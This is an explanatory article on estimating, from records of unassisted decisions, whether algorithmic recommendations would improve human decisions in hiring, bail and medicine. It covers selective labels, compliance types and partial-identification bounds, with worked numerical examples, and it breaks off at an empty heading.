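# Estimating whether algorithmic recommendations improve human decisions when only unassisted decisions have been recorded

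## The question and the terms needed to state it

An algorithmic recommendation is advice that software computes from the recorded facts of a case and shows to a person, who then makes the decision. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses the example of federal pretrial officers in the United States, who see a risk assessment before they set bail. Doctors and hiring managers work with similar tools. An organisation considering such a tool wants to know whether its people would make better decisions with the advice than without it. Often the only evidence available is a record of decisions they made alone.

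Suppose a firm has a hiring manager and the records of 1,000 past applicants. Each record holds the features on the application form, X, and the manager's decision, D0, which is 1 for hire and 0 for reject. For the people she hired, it also says whether they turned out good or bad at the job. No recommendation system existed at the time, so D0 is an unassisted decision and the records are baseline data. The firm is considering a tool that would compute a recommendation, R, from X. R can be "hire" (1), "do not hire" (0) or no advice at all, and the manager would keep the last word. Since R depends only on X, the firm can run the tool over the old files:

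| Recommendation (R) | Manager hired (D0 = 1) | Manager rejected (D0 = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hire | 100: 40 good, 60 bad | 200: outcome unknown |
| Hire | 150: 130 good, 20 bad | 150: outcome unknown |
| No advice | 150: 110 good, 40 bad | 250: outcome unknown |
| All applicants | 400: 280 good, 120 bad | 600: outcome unknown |

Count a good hire as +1, a bad hire as −1 and a rejection as 0. Alone, the manager scored 280 − 120 = 160, or 0.16 per applicant. The firm wants to know how far that figure would have moved had she seen the recommendations. If D is the decision she takes with the tool in use, the quantity wanted is the average outcome of the assisted decisions minus the average outcome of the unassisted ones:

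E[Y(D)] − E[Y(D0)]

Here E[ ] is an average over applicants, and Y( ) is a potential outcome.

### Outcomes on file and outcomes missing

A potential outcome is the outcome a case would have under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. In the hiring example, each applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if hired and Y(0) if rejected. Y(0) is always 0, so only Y(1) is uncertain. In medicine both may be uncertain, because a doctor who treats a patient never learns how that patient would have done untreated. A mistake is an unassisted decision whose reversal would have given a better outcome. In hiring, this means hiring a bad applicant or rejecting a good one. The firm knows that 120 of its hires were mistakes, but it cannot count its mistaken rejections.

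Writing the outcome as Y(1) or Y(0) assumes that it depends on the decision and not on how the manager reached it. McLaughlin and Spiess call this assumption exclusion. It would fail if, for example, the manager put less effort into training people she had hired on an algorithm's advice. The notation also assumes that a recorded outcome of "good" measures what the firm cares about. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, point out that recorded labels are often stand-ins, such as a supervisor's review for actual job performance. Methods for handling missing outcomes do not correct a poor stand-in.

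The blank right-hand column is an instance of selective labels, where the outcome needed to judge a decision is recorded only for cases decided one way, and the decision-maker chose which cases those were. In the standard example, bail, a judge learns whether a defendant returns to court only after releasing that defendant. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats bail, loan approval and hiring as having the same structure, in which the label is recorded when D = 1 and missing when D = 0.

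Outcomes are missing for only one of the two kinds of disagreement between the human and the algorithm. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a student consultant to a microlending company. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, repayment data showed whether the model was right. When the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment data to check. The firm in the example has the same problem. It can check the tool's advice not to hire 100 people it did hire, 60 of whom were bad hires, but it can't check the advice to hire 150 people it turned away.

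Even if most hired applicants with a given work history did well, we can't assume that most rejected applicants with that history would have done well too, so we can't simply fill in the blanks from the left-hand column. The manager treated the two groups differently for some reason that the form does not contain. What the decision-maker knows about a case and the records lack is called private information (U). Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of a physician looking at a fresh test result and a social worker weighing what someone said on the phone. The manager's private information comes from the interview. If she used it well, the people she rejected were worse than their forms suggest. She may also have hired people she got along with, a possibility McLaughlin and Spiess allow for, in which case the rejected applicants could be as good as the hired ones or better.

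A model trained on the recorded outcomes has the same limitation. As De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, the model estimates the probability of the outcome for people with features X whom a human selected, P(Y | X, D = 1), but the question concerns everyone with features X, P(Y | X). The two probabilities are equal if selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same X. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under an assumption of this kind, but only ranges when the judge sees more than the recorded features.

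### Why the algorithm's accuracy does not settle the question

If someone filled in the whole right-hand column, the firm would know how often the tool's advice was correct, but not whether the advice helps. Suppose the manager changes her decisions only among the 100 hires the tool advises against. If she follows the advice every time, she avoids 60 bad hires and loses 40 good ones, so her total rises from 160 to 180. If she follows it only for the 60 bad hires, because the warning confirms a doubt she already had, her total rises to 220. If she follows it only for the 40 good ones, her total falls to 120. The recommendations and their accuracy are the same in all three scenarios.

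Real decision-makers do depart this far from what accuracy alone would predict. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical care physicians chose treatments for difficult sepsis cases, with advice on all but one case. Five experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have given them only 31.8%. The gain over unaided decisions was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the experiment does not establish that the advice helped. It does show that a forecast based on the quality of the advice would have been badly wrong, because it would have predicted a large loss.

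The most accurate algorithm is not necessarily the best adviser. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online hiring game in which subjects knew the role each applicant wanted and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Subjects made 69.5% of decisions correctly without advice, and 76.2% with the recommendations that would have made the fewest errors on their own. They reached 81.6% with recommendations computed without the engineering applicants. Subjects already knew that every engineering applicant was good, so advice tuned to the other applicants gave them more information they didn't already have.

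### Four ways to respond to advice

To keep track of all this, McLaughlin and Spiess give each case potential decisions alongside its potential outcomes. For every applicant there is a decision the manager would take if the tool recommended rejection, one she would take if it gave no advice, and one she would take if it recommended hiring. Each can be 0 or 1, which makes eight patterns, and these fall into four response types:

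| Response | Decision if advised not to hire | Decision with no advice | Decision if advised to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 or 1 | same | same |
| Comply | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Defy | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Change | opposite of the no-advice decision | 0 or 1 | opposite of the no-advice decision |

A manager who ignores the tool makes the same decision she would have made without it. One who complies follows the recommendation, and one who defies does the opposite. A manager who fits the "change" pattern reverses the decision she would have made without the tool, whichever recommendation she receives.

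The monotonicity assumption rules out defiance and change by requiring that advice move a decision only towards the recommended action. A "hire" recommendation may turn a rejection into a hire but never a hire into a rejection, and the reverse holds for "do not hire". McLaughlin and Spiess defend this on the ground that defying advice makes sense mainly when the tool is bad or the manager's incentives are perverse. The assumption is reasonable, but no data set can confirm it directly, because only one of the three decisions ever happens for any one applicant. It could plausibly fail if advice makes people think harder about a case, as several of the sepsis physicians wrote that it had. For example, a "do not hire" recommendation might prompt a manager who was about to reject an applicant to recheck the file and hire them instead.

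With monotonicity in place, two variables describe the response. Compliance, C, is 1 if the manager would adopt whichever recommendation the tool shows in this case, and 0 if she would ignore it. The active decision, A, is the one she takes when the tool is in use but gives no advice, or when she ignores its advice. The final decision is then

D = R if the tool gives advice and C = 1; otherwise D = A.

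A need not equal D0, because the absence of a recommendation is informative when the tool usually gives one, and because a manager with fewer hard cases may spend longer on each. A and C also depend on the tool, since a manager would presumably treat a "hire" recommendation differently if the tool recommended hiring everybody.

Putting the identity into the quantity the firm wants splits it into two parts:

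E[Y(D)] − E[Y(D0)] = E[Y(A) − Y(D0)] + E[(Y(R) − Y(A)) × C]

where the last term is zero for cases without advice. The first part is the change in the decisions the manager still makes for herself. The second is the gain or loss in the cases where she takes advice that differs from her own choice. If A equals D0, only the second part remains, and its sign depends on whether she gives way more often when she was wrong than when she was right. Following advice in some cases and not others, in a way related to whether the unassisted decision was wrong, is selective compliance, and the compliance ratio, κ, is an assumed minimum for how strongly it runs in the helpful direction. The sepsis study marks a limit of the scheme. Much of the physicians' success came from choosing a treatment next to the recommended one on a grid of fluid and drug options, which is neither complying nor ignoring. A yes-or-no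 decision has no room for that response.

### Identification, and where the ideas come from

The baseline data contain X, D0 and the outcomes of past hires, and R follows from X. They lack the outcomes of rejected applicants and all values of C and A. More data of the same kind would not fill these gaps. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample gets. A quantity is point-identified if the data and assumptions together fix its value, and partially identified if they fix only a range. For example, at least 280 of the 1,000 applicants were good, and at most 880 were, if every rejected applicant would have done well. The share of good applicants therefore lies between 28% and 88%, and a million applicants in the same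 proportions would give the same range. These bounds are sharp, meaning that they are the narrowest range consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. The share also lies between 20% and 95%, but that range is less informative. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such a range an outer region and notes that it can still be enough, for instance to show that a policy does no harm.

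This kind of reasoning became a research programme around 1990. In *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, Manski (1990) asked what we can learn from data about the average outcome of a treatment without assuming anything about how people came to receive it. Until then, most researchers had treated identification as all or nothing and added assumptions until they got a single number.

The vocabulary of compliance comes from separate research on instruments, which are outside factors that nudge people into or out of a treatment. Imbens and Angrist (1994) studied them in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. In the Vietnam-era draft, a low lottery number made military service more likely. Comparing men by lottery number gives the effect of service on earnings for those who would have served with a low number but not with a high one. This argument needs monotonicity,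 which Imbens and Angrist call "fundamentally untestable". They say it probably fails when two officials screen applicants on several criteria, because the more lenient official would have to accept everyone the stricter one accepts. Advice to a single manager is an easier case because the comparison is between the same person with and without a recommendation. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin worked out the response types in 1996, and McLaughlin and Spiess adapted them by treating the recommendation as the instrument.

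When the instrument is the advice itself, the compliers are the cases in which the tool's recommendation could change the decision. The firm has good reason to care about these cases, so Manski's long-standing objection that an effect on compliers alone is of little use for policy has less force here. However, nobody in the baseline data received any advice, so the instrument never varied. A randomised trial would supply that variation.

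The most recent of these contributions is the name "selective labels", which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) while comparing machine predictions with human decisions in bail, health care and insurance. Their method uses differences between decision-makers to address the missing outcomes. It compares the machine's decisions with the human's, so it does not show how a human would respond to the machine's advice.

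## What records of unassisted decisions show without further assumptions

Baseline data cannot show what the manager would have done with advice, but they do limit how much the advice could have gained or lost. The limits follow from the two-part expression for the gain, E[Y(A) − Y(D0)] + E[(Y(R) − Y(A)) × C]. Assume for now that the active decision A equals D0, so that the manager decides as she always did whenever the tool gives no advice or she ignores it. The first part is then zero, and D0 can replace A in the second:

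E[Y(D)] − E[Y(D0)] = E[(Y(R) − Y(D0)) × C]

The only applicants who contribute to this average are those for whom the advice contradicts her and she gives way. Some are people she would have hired and now drops, and the rest are people she would have rejected and now takes on. Added up over all applicants:

Total gain = sum of [Y(0) − Y(1)] over the hires she drops + sum of [Y(1) − Y(0)] over the rejected applicants she takes on

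McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same split for the general case in which A may differ from D0. The designer of a tool that advises needs the average effect of hiring among the applicants whose decision the advice would change. This can be very different from the average effect among all applicants with given features, which the designer would need if the tool made the hiring decisions itself.

### Which outcomes the files contain

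In hiring, Y(0) is 0 for everyone, so rejecting someone who was hired changes the total by −Y(1), and hiring someone who was rejected changes it by Y(1). The firm's files contain Y(1) for everyone the decision-maker hired, so when the advice is "do not hire" for one of those people, the only unknown is whether she would have followed it. When the advice is "hire" for someone she rejected, the firm doesn't know whether she would have followed it or how the applicant would have done.

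How much the missing outcomes matter depends on which way a tool tends to disagree with the people it advises. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, that recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets an arrestee go without a deposit. In 943 cases a judge decided without seeing the recommendation, and in 284 of them the judge and the tool disagreed. In 195 of those, the tool recommended cash bail for someone the judge released on a signature bond, so there is a record of whether that person missed a court date or engaged in new criminal activity. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail and the tool recommended a signature bond, so there is no record of what the person would have done on a signature bond. About two thirds of the disagreements have recorded outcomes because the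 tool was harsher than the judge, and a more lenient tool would have been harder to check against the same records.

Bail resembles hiring only if the payoff of imposing cash bail is known. Ben-Michael and colleagues score each decision by whether it suits what the arrestee would do if released on a signature bond, so their calculation uses only one potential outcome. In practice, the consequences of cash bail vary more than those of rejecting a job applicant, because some arrestees pay and go free.

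### Manski's worst-case reasoning

The standard way to handle the missing outcomes is to try the worst and best values they could have. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, set this out two years before his better-known article on treatment effects. Let y be the outcome, and let z be 1 if someone recorded it and 0 if not. For people with features x, the average outcome is a weighted average of the two groups:

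E(y | x) = E(y | x, z = 1) × P(z = 1 | x) + E(y | x, z = 0) × P(z = 0 | x)

The data supply every term on the right except E(y | x, z = 0), the average among people whose outcomes are missing. If y always lies between K0 and K1, so does this average. Substituting K0 for it gives the lowest possible value of E(y | x), and substituting K1 gives the highest. The distance between them is (K1 − K0) × P(z = 0 | x). If 40% of outcomes are missing, this distance is 40% of the range from K0 to K1, whatever the recorded outcomes are.

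Manski tried this on a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and found 64 of them again six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The share of all 106 men who had a home was therefore between 20% (21 men, if none of the 42 missing men had one) and 59% (63 men, if all of them did). Of the 31 women interviewed, the researchers found only 14 again, and 3 of those had a home. The range for women is wider, from 10% to 65%, because a larger share of them was missing. The samples are small, and the ranges ignore sampling error. But the calculation requires no assumptions about why people could not be found, and it is enough to reject, for example, a claim that three quarters of the men had found homes.

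*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces worst-case bounds to Cochran, who used them in 1953 for surveys with missing data but gave them up because they were often very conservative. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to bounds on the effect of algorithmic recommendations. The argument for computing them anyway is that they show how much of a later, sharper conclusion comes from the data and how much from assumptions. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) describes a trade-off in which stronger assumptions allow stronger conclusions but make them less credible.

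### The range for 1,000 similar applicants

Advice adds a second unknown, C, but the same reasoning works because C can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the firm has a second batch of 1,000 applicants, all with identical recorded features. The tool uses only those features, so it must give them all the same recommendation. The manager, who also interviewed them, rejected 400 and hired 600, of whom 360 succeeded and 240 failed. On the same scoring as before, her unassisted total was +120.

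| Advice to all 1,000 | Decisions it can change | Their outcomes if hired | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hire | 600 hires | 360 succeeded, 240 failed | −360 to +240 |
| Hire | 400 rejections | unknown | −400 to +400 |
| No advice | none | | 0 |

With "do not hire" advice, the worst result is that she drops all 360 people who would have succeeded and keeps all 240 who would fail. The best is that she keeps the 360 and drops the 240. With "hire" advice, both extremes have her taking on all 400 rejected applicants, who all fail in the worst case and all succeed in the best. None of the recorded decisions involved a recommendation, so the records are consistent with all four results, and the bounds are sharp.

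The records don't rule out that advising "do not hire" would help, even in a group where 60% of hires succeeded and the firm would lose 120 if the manager always followed the advice. It could help because she might drop mainly the hires she already had doubts about. She might also do the opposite, keeping people she hired for poor reasons and dropping those of whom she had a sound but less vivid impression.

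Both ranges include zero, and would for any numbers, because the manager might have ignored every recommendation. So baseline data alone can't establish that advice would help or that it would do harm, however many records the firm has.

In the firm's first batch of files, the tool advised against 100 of the manager's hires, which, as before, could change her total by −40 to +60. It also advised hiring 150 people she had rejected, which could change the total by −150 to +150. Nothing in the data connects her response in one group to her response in the other, so the combined change could be anywhere from −190 to +210, compared with an unassisted total of 160. Three quarters of the width of that range comes from the "hire" advice. If the firm switched that advice off and the manager otherwise responded as before, the range would shrink to −40 to +60, but the firm would lose any chance of recovering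 good applicants she had overlooked.

These ranges already rely on monotonicity and on A being equal to D0. Without either assumption, "do not hire" advice could lead her to hire some of the 400 applicants in the second batch she would otherwise have rejected. She might defy the advice, or become more generous overall because a tool was now checking her work. Then all 1,000 decisions could change, and the range would run from −760 to +640. Molinari recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. Here, the two together cut the width from 1,400 to 600. They also limit the effects of "do not hire" advice to cases with known outcomes.

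The choice of score also affects what the records can show. Scoring a good hire as +1 and a bad one as −1 limits the outcome by definition, but a firm might prefer to count the profit each employee brings in, which has no obvious upper or lower limit. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, shows that if any outcomes are missing and the outcome has no limits, the data place no bounds on its average. They still bound the share of people above or below any chosen figure, and they bound the median if more than half the outcomes are recorded. For "hire" advice, a firm that counts profit therefore has no worst-case figure for its average gain unless it can say how good or bad an employee could be. For "do not hire" advice, it has a worst-case figure even without such limits, because the worst the manager can do is drop every profitable hire in the files, and the firm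 knows how much profit each of them brought in.

### When neither payoff is known in advance

Most medical decisions lack the fixed payoff that makes "do not hire" advice relatively easy to assess. Suppose a doctor saw 1,000 patients with the same recorded features. She treated 600, of whom 360 recovered, and left 400 untreated, of whom 100 recovered. A recovery counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0.

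Advice not to treat would change decisions only among the 600 treated patients. The records show how they did with treatment, but the gain also depends on how they would have done without it. In the worst case, the doctor follows the advice for all 360 who recovered, and none of them would have recovered without treatment. In the best case, she follows it for the 240 who did not recover, and all of them would have recovered without treatment. The number of recoveries could therefore fall by as many as 360 or rise by as many as 240. By the same reasoning, advice to treat could lower it by as many as 100 or raise it by as many as 300.

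The first of these ranges is the same as the range for "do not hire" advice, but it is much harder to narrow. If the hiring manager were certain to follow every recommendation, the firm could calculate the effect of "do not hire" advice exactly, as a loss of 120. The same certainty about the doctor would not narrow either medical range, because the records don't show the outcome of switching a decision in either direction.

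The same gap limits what we can learn from the records about the treatment's effect. Between 36% and 76% of the patients would have recovered if the doctor had treated everyone, and between 10% and 70% if she had treated no one. Treating everyone instead of no one could therefore lower the recovery rate by as much as 34 percentage points or raise it by as much as 66. Without data, the effect could lie anywhere from −100 to +100 points. Manski shows that data of this kind always halve the width of that range, but that the narrower range always includes zero. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) credits these bounds to Robins (1989) and Manski (1990), who found them independently, and notes that they are sharp, meaning as narrow as the data allow without further assumptions.

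An organisation considering advice for a doctor who already treats some patients and not others needs to know whether a recommendation would improve on her choices. Comparing the results of treating everyone with those of treating no one does not answer that question. Even a treatment known to help on average could make a poor blanket recommendation if she already gives it to everyone it helps.

### What a known compliance rate adds

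A firm might hope to do better by finding out how often managers follow such tools. Suppose it somehow learns what share of the 600 hires the manager would drop on "do not hire" advice. Let n be the number she drops and b the number of failures among them. The other n − b are people who would have succeeded, so the total changes by

b − (n − b) = 2b − n

There are only 240 failures, so b can't exceed 240, and it can't exceed n. There are only 360 successes, so once she drops more than 360 people, at least n − 360 of them must be failures. These limits on b give the following ranges:

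| Compliance rate among the 600 | Hires dropped (n) | Failures among them (b) | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 180 | 0 to 180 | −180 to +180 |
| 50% | 300 | 0 to 240 | −300 to +180 |
| 70% | 420 | 60 to 240 | −300 to +60 |
| 100% | 600 | 240 | −120 |

At 50%, for example, the best case is that the 300 people she drops include all 240 failures. The other 60 are then successes, so the gain is 240 − 60 = 180. In the worst case, all 300 are successes.

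Researchers have met the same arithmetic in other settings. In *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment* (Manski, 2018), a clinician knows how common a disease is among patients with certain features and what share of them have some further trait, such as heavy drinking. The clinician wants the risk among those with the trait. If the overall rate is p and the share with the trait is c, the rate among them lies between

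(p − (1 − c)) / c and p / c

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. Manski traces the formula to a sketch by Duncan and Davis in 1953. In the hiring example, p is the 40% failure rate among hires and c is the compliance rate. With c at 70%, between 14% and 57% of the people the manager drops would have failed, which is the 60 to 240 in the table.

The range is widest when compliance is moderate. When the manager rarely follows the advice, few decisions change, so there is little to gain or lose. When she nearly always follows it, she drops nearly the whole group, and the firm knows how the whole group turned out. In between, she changes many decisions and could have dropped many different sets of people. In this example, the width is at its maximum of 480 for compliance rates from 40% to 60%.

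Half compliance produces half the effect of full compliance, a loss of 60, only if the people she drops succeed and fail in the same proportions as all the people she hired. Otherwise the effect can range from −300 to +180, well outside the span between no compliance (0) and full compliance (−120). *The Mixing Problem in Program Evaluation* (Manski, 1993) examines the closely related question of what can be learned about a programme in which treatment varies from person to person, using evidence from programmes that treat everyone alike. It illustrates the problem with an experiment with preschool children.

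If compliance is high enough, the records do show whether the advice helps or harms. Only 240 of the 600 people would have failed, so if the manager drops more than 480, over half of those dropped must be people who would have succeeded. The advice is therefore certain to do harm when compliance is above 80%. The threshold is also 80% for the 100 hires in the first batch that the tool advised against, but 60 of them were bad and 40 good, so above it the advice is certain to help. In general, the direction of the effect is known once the manager drops more than twice as many people as there are cases of the rarer outcome. If successes and failures are equally common, no compliance rate can show a gain or a loss.

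Few tools are likely to reach such rates when their recommendations differ from what the person would have decided alone. In McLaughlin and Spiess's online hiring game, subjects went against 20% to 28% of recommendations, depending on the algorithm. They therefore agreed with 72% to 80%, including all the cases in which they would have made the recommended decision anyway.

Agreement is also the figure an organisation is most likely to have from another tool's users, and it is easy to mistake for compliance. Suppose a vendor reports that managers' decisions match its recommendations 70% of the time. If the tool advises rejecting all 1,000 applicants in the second batch, 70% agreement means 700 rejections. The manager rejected 400 of those people without help, so she has changed 300 of her 600 hires to rejections. Her compliance rate is therefore 50%, and the range to use is −300 to +180,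 not the −300 to +60 in the table's 70% row.

In the Wisconsin data, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations 69.9% of the time when the judge had not seen them and 75.5% of the time when the judge had, according to figures from Ben-Michael and colleagues. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the advice. If advice only moves decisions towards the recommendation and A equals D0, the judge switched to the recommendation in slightly less than a fifth of the cases where the judge would otherwise have decided differently.

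A rough estimate of compliance may not narrow the bounds. If the firm knows only that the rate among the 600 is between 40% and 60%, the bounds still run from −360 (the worst result at 60%) to +240 (the best result at 40%), as they did before it knew anything about compliance.

"Hire" advice is even worse in this respect. If the manager hires a known share c of the 400 applicants she rejected, the total could change by between −400c and +400c. That range is −120 to +120 at 30% compliance, −200 to +200 at 50%, and −400 to +400 at 100%. It widens as compliance rises but always includes both gains and losses, because all of the people she hires might have succeeded or all might have failed. The compliance rate therefore can't show whether the advice would help without some information about how the rejected applicants would have done.

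## Assumptions about the outcomes that were never observed

In the second batch, the manager hired 600 of 1,000 applicants with identical recorded features. The worst-case bounds allow for the possibility that all 400 rejected applicants would have succeeded, or that all would have failed. Few people would believe either extreme, and researchers who work with selective labels rule them out by making assumptions, some much stronger than others.

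A little notation makes the assumptions easier to compare. Among applicants with recorded features x, let h(x) be the share the manager hired, p1(x) the share of those hires who succeeded, and p0(x) the share of rejected applicants who would have succeeded if hired. If the firm hired everyone with those features, the success rate would be

p(x) = h(x) × p1(x) + (1 − h(x)) × p0(x)

In the second batch, h and p1 are both 60%. Only p0 is missing.

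### Assuming that the form explains who was hired

The simplest assumption, which statisticians call ignorable selection, is that p0(x) equals p1(x). It means that among applicants with the same recorded features, the manager's decision was unrelated to whether they would succeed if hired. Under this assumption, 60% of the 400 rejected applicants in the second batch, or 240 people, would have succeeded. Hiring all 400 would have added 240 − 160 = 80 to the total.

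When there are many kinds of applicant, researchers often do this calculation by weighting. Each hired applicant counts as 1/h(x) applicants with the same features, so the 360 recorded successes become 360/0.6 = 600 successes among all 1,000 applicants. If the manager rarely hired applicants of some kind, the few she hired get large weights.

The assumption that selection is unrelated to outcomes among people with the same recorded features would hold if a lottery decided who was selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* describes a rule in which the recorded features set each person's chance of selection and an independent random draw decides the result. Managers don't hire by lottery, so a firm has to argue that its records include everything the manager knew that bears on the outcome. Anything else that influenced the decision, such as a full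 schedule or a monthly quota, must be unrelated to the applicants' prospects. The same paper lists interviews, free text and unlogged history as examples of "soft information" that can break the assumption.

Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants interviewed well and half interviewed badly, but nobody recorded which. Of those who interviewed well, 70% would succeed, compared with 30% of those who interviewed badly. The manager hired 450 who interviewed well and 150 who interviewed badly, so her hires include 315 + 45 = 360 successes, as in the files. But the 400 people she rejected are 50 who interviewed well and 350 who interviewed badly, and only 35 + 105 = 140 of them, or 35%, would have succeeded. Hiring them all would have lowered the total by 120 instead of raising it by 80.

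The firm could not detect the error from its files, and the error could have the opposite sign if she had favoured people she got along with. Recording an interview grade would solve the problem in this example, because selection is ignorable among applicants with the same form and the same grade. A firm that may later want to evaluate a tool therefore has a reason to start recording what its managers learn in interviews.

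Applicants' choices, as well as the manager's, may determine which outcomes are observed. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) discusses a bank that learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan and the applicant accepts the terms. Some applicants decline because another lender has made them an offer, and that offer may reflect their finances. Job applicants turn down offers too, so even a complete record of what the manager knew might not fully explain which outcomes are missing.

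Assuming ignorable selection is also of little use for kinds of applicant nobody hired. If no manager ever hired anyone without a degree, h(x) is 0 for those applicants and there are no outcomes to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for selection often fail on selective labels even when the decision-makers have no private information. It proposes using agreement among experts instead, by recording the missing outcome as bad when several of them consistently reject a certain kind of case. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but it builds their shared judgement into the data. A hiring tool trained on that data could not identify good applicants whom every manager overlooks, who might be the applicants for whom its advice would have been most valuable.

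### Limiting the gap between hired and rejected applicants

Instead of assuming that hired and rejected applicants would do equally well, a firm can assume that the difference between them is not too large. Rambachan and colleagues define a confounding function, which is the difference in success rates between unselected and selected cases with the same features:

δ(x) = p0(x) − p1(x)

The researcher chooses a lower and an upper limit for δ(x), and these may vary with x. Since

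p(x) = p1(x) + (1 − h(x)) × δ(x)

limits on the gap give limits on the overall success rate. If both limits are 0, selection is ignorable. If they are −p1(x) and 1 − p1(x), the largest gaps that are arithmetically possible, the result is Manski's worst-case range. The useful choices lie in between.

Suppose the firm believes that the rejected applicants' success rate would have been 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the 60% rate among those hired. Their rate would then be between 30% and 50%, so between 120 and 200 of the 400 would have succeeded. The success rate for all 1,000 applicants would be between 48% and 56%. Hiring all 400 would have changed the total by between −160 and 0, so the firm would at best have broken even on them.

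Someone has to choose the limits, because the baseline data don't supply them. Rambachan and colleagues offer several ways to choose, one of which is to assume that p0(x) lies between two multiples of p1(x). They note that lenders do something similar when they adjust the default rate of accepted applicants to guess the rate among those they refused. In the second batch, multiples of 1/2 and 5/6 give the same range, 30% to 50%, as the fixed gap of 10 to 30 points. But for a group in which 90% of hires succeeded, the multiples would give 45% to 75% and the fixed gap 60% to 80%. A firm with many kinds of applicant therefore has to decide which form of the assumption it believes.

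Another way is to use a proxy, a related outcome that the firm can observe for everyone. For instance, whether a borrower defaulted on a credit card helps predict whether they would have defaulted on a mortgage. This assumes that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often for selected and unselected people with the same features.

Suppose a public register shows which of the 1,000 applicants were still working in the trade two years later. Among those the manager hired, the register matched the firm's own verdict 70% of the time. Of the 400 she rejected, 80 were still in the trade. If the register is wrong equally often for them, it is wrong for 120 of the 400. At most 200 would have succeeded, if all 120 errors are people who left the trade and the 80 who stayed would all have succeeded. At least 40 would have succeeded, because even if all 80 who stayed would have failed, the other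 40 errors are people who left but would have succeeded.

This uses more evidence than a guess about the gap, but the agreement rate may well differ between the two groups. For example, people the firm hired may have stayed in the trade because it hired them.

Many other methods assume a limit on how strongly private information could have influenced the decision, rather than on how much outcomes could differ. Rambachan and colleagues argue that this influence is hard to reason about when judges, doctors or managers made the decisions. A firm may find it easier to discuss how much worse its rejected applicants would have done.

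The firm may not need to know the exact gap. If half of the 400 would have succeeded, which is a gap of 10 points, hiring them all breaks even. If the people who know the firm's interviews are confident that the true gap is larger, they can conclude that hiring everyone would have done harm, even if they disagree about whether the gap is 15 points or 30. Rambachan and colleagues recommend reporting such a breakdown level, the point at which a conclusion stops holding.

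Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications submitted to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications became loans, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. Because default is a bad outcome, the assumptions are in the opposite direction from those for hiring. They assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same features, and allowed them to be up to two or three times as likely.

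The choice of score affected which borrowers looked safe. One score was trained only on funded loans. The other was a cautious score that used the highest default risk the assumption allowed, with a maximum factor of two. If the bank lent only to the third of applicants who looked least risky, switching scores would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

It also affected how accurate the score trained on funded loans appeared to be. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a score rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, where 50% is no better than chance. Under ignorable selection, this probability was 63.7%. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, it could be anywhere from 57.5% to 70.5%. A bank would probably want to know where in that range its score falls, but it can't find out from its records.

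A comparison between income groups was more robust. Among funded loans, the score's average squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. The ranges for the two groups began to overlap only when the maximum factor reached 1.69. The score can therefore be equally accurate for both groups only if unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same features, and people who know the lending business can argue about whether that is plausible.

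### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Other managers' decisions also provide evidence. A more lenient manager might have hired someone whom a strict manager rejected, and the firm would then know how that person did. If the firm assigns applicants to managers at random, the lenient manager's hires show how some of the strict manager's rejected applicants would have done.

The assigned manager then serves as an instrument, as the lottery number did in studies of the Vietnam-era draft. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* sets out three conditions this requires. Managers must differ in whom they hire even among applicants with the same features. Assignment must be unrelated to private information and to the applicants' prospects, as it would be under a lottery. The manager must affect the recorded outcome only through the hiring decision.

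Each condition can fail. For example, a personnel office may send difficult applicants to its most experienced manager. The paper treats the last condition as automatically satisfied, because the recorded label depends only on the decision and the true outcome. But that condition may not hold in hiring, since managers often supervise the people they hire, and the same person might do well under one manager and badly under another.

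#### Contraction

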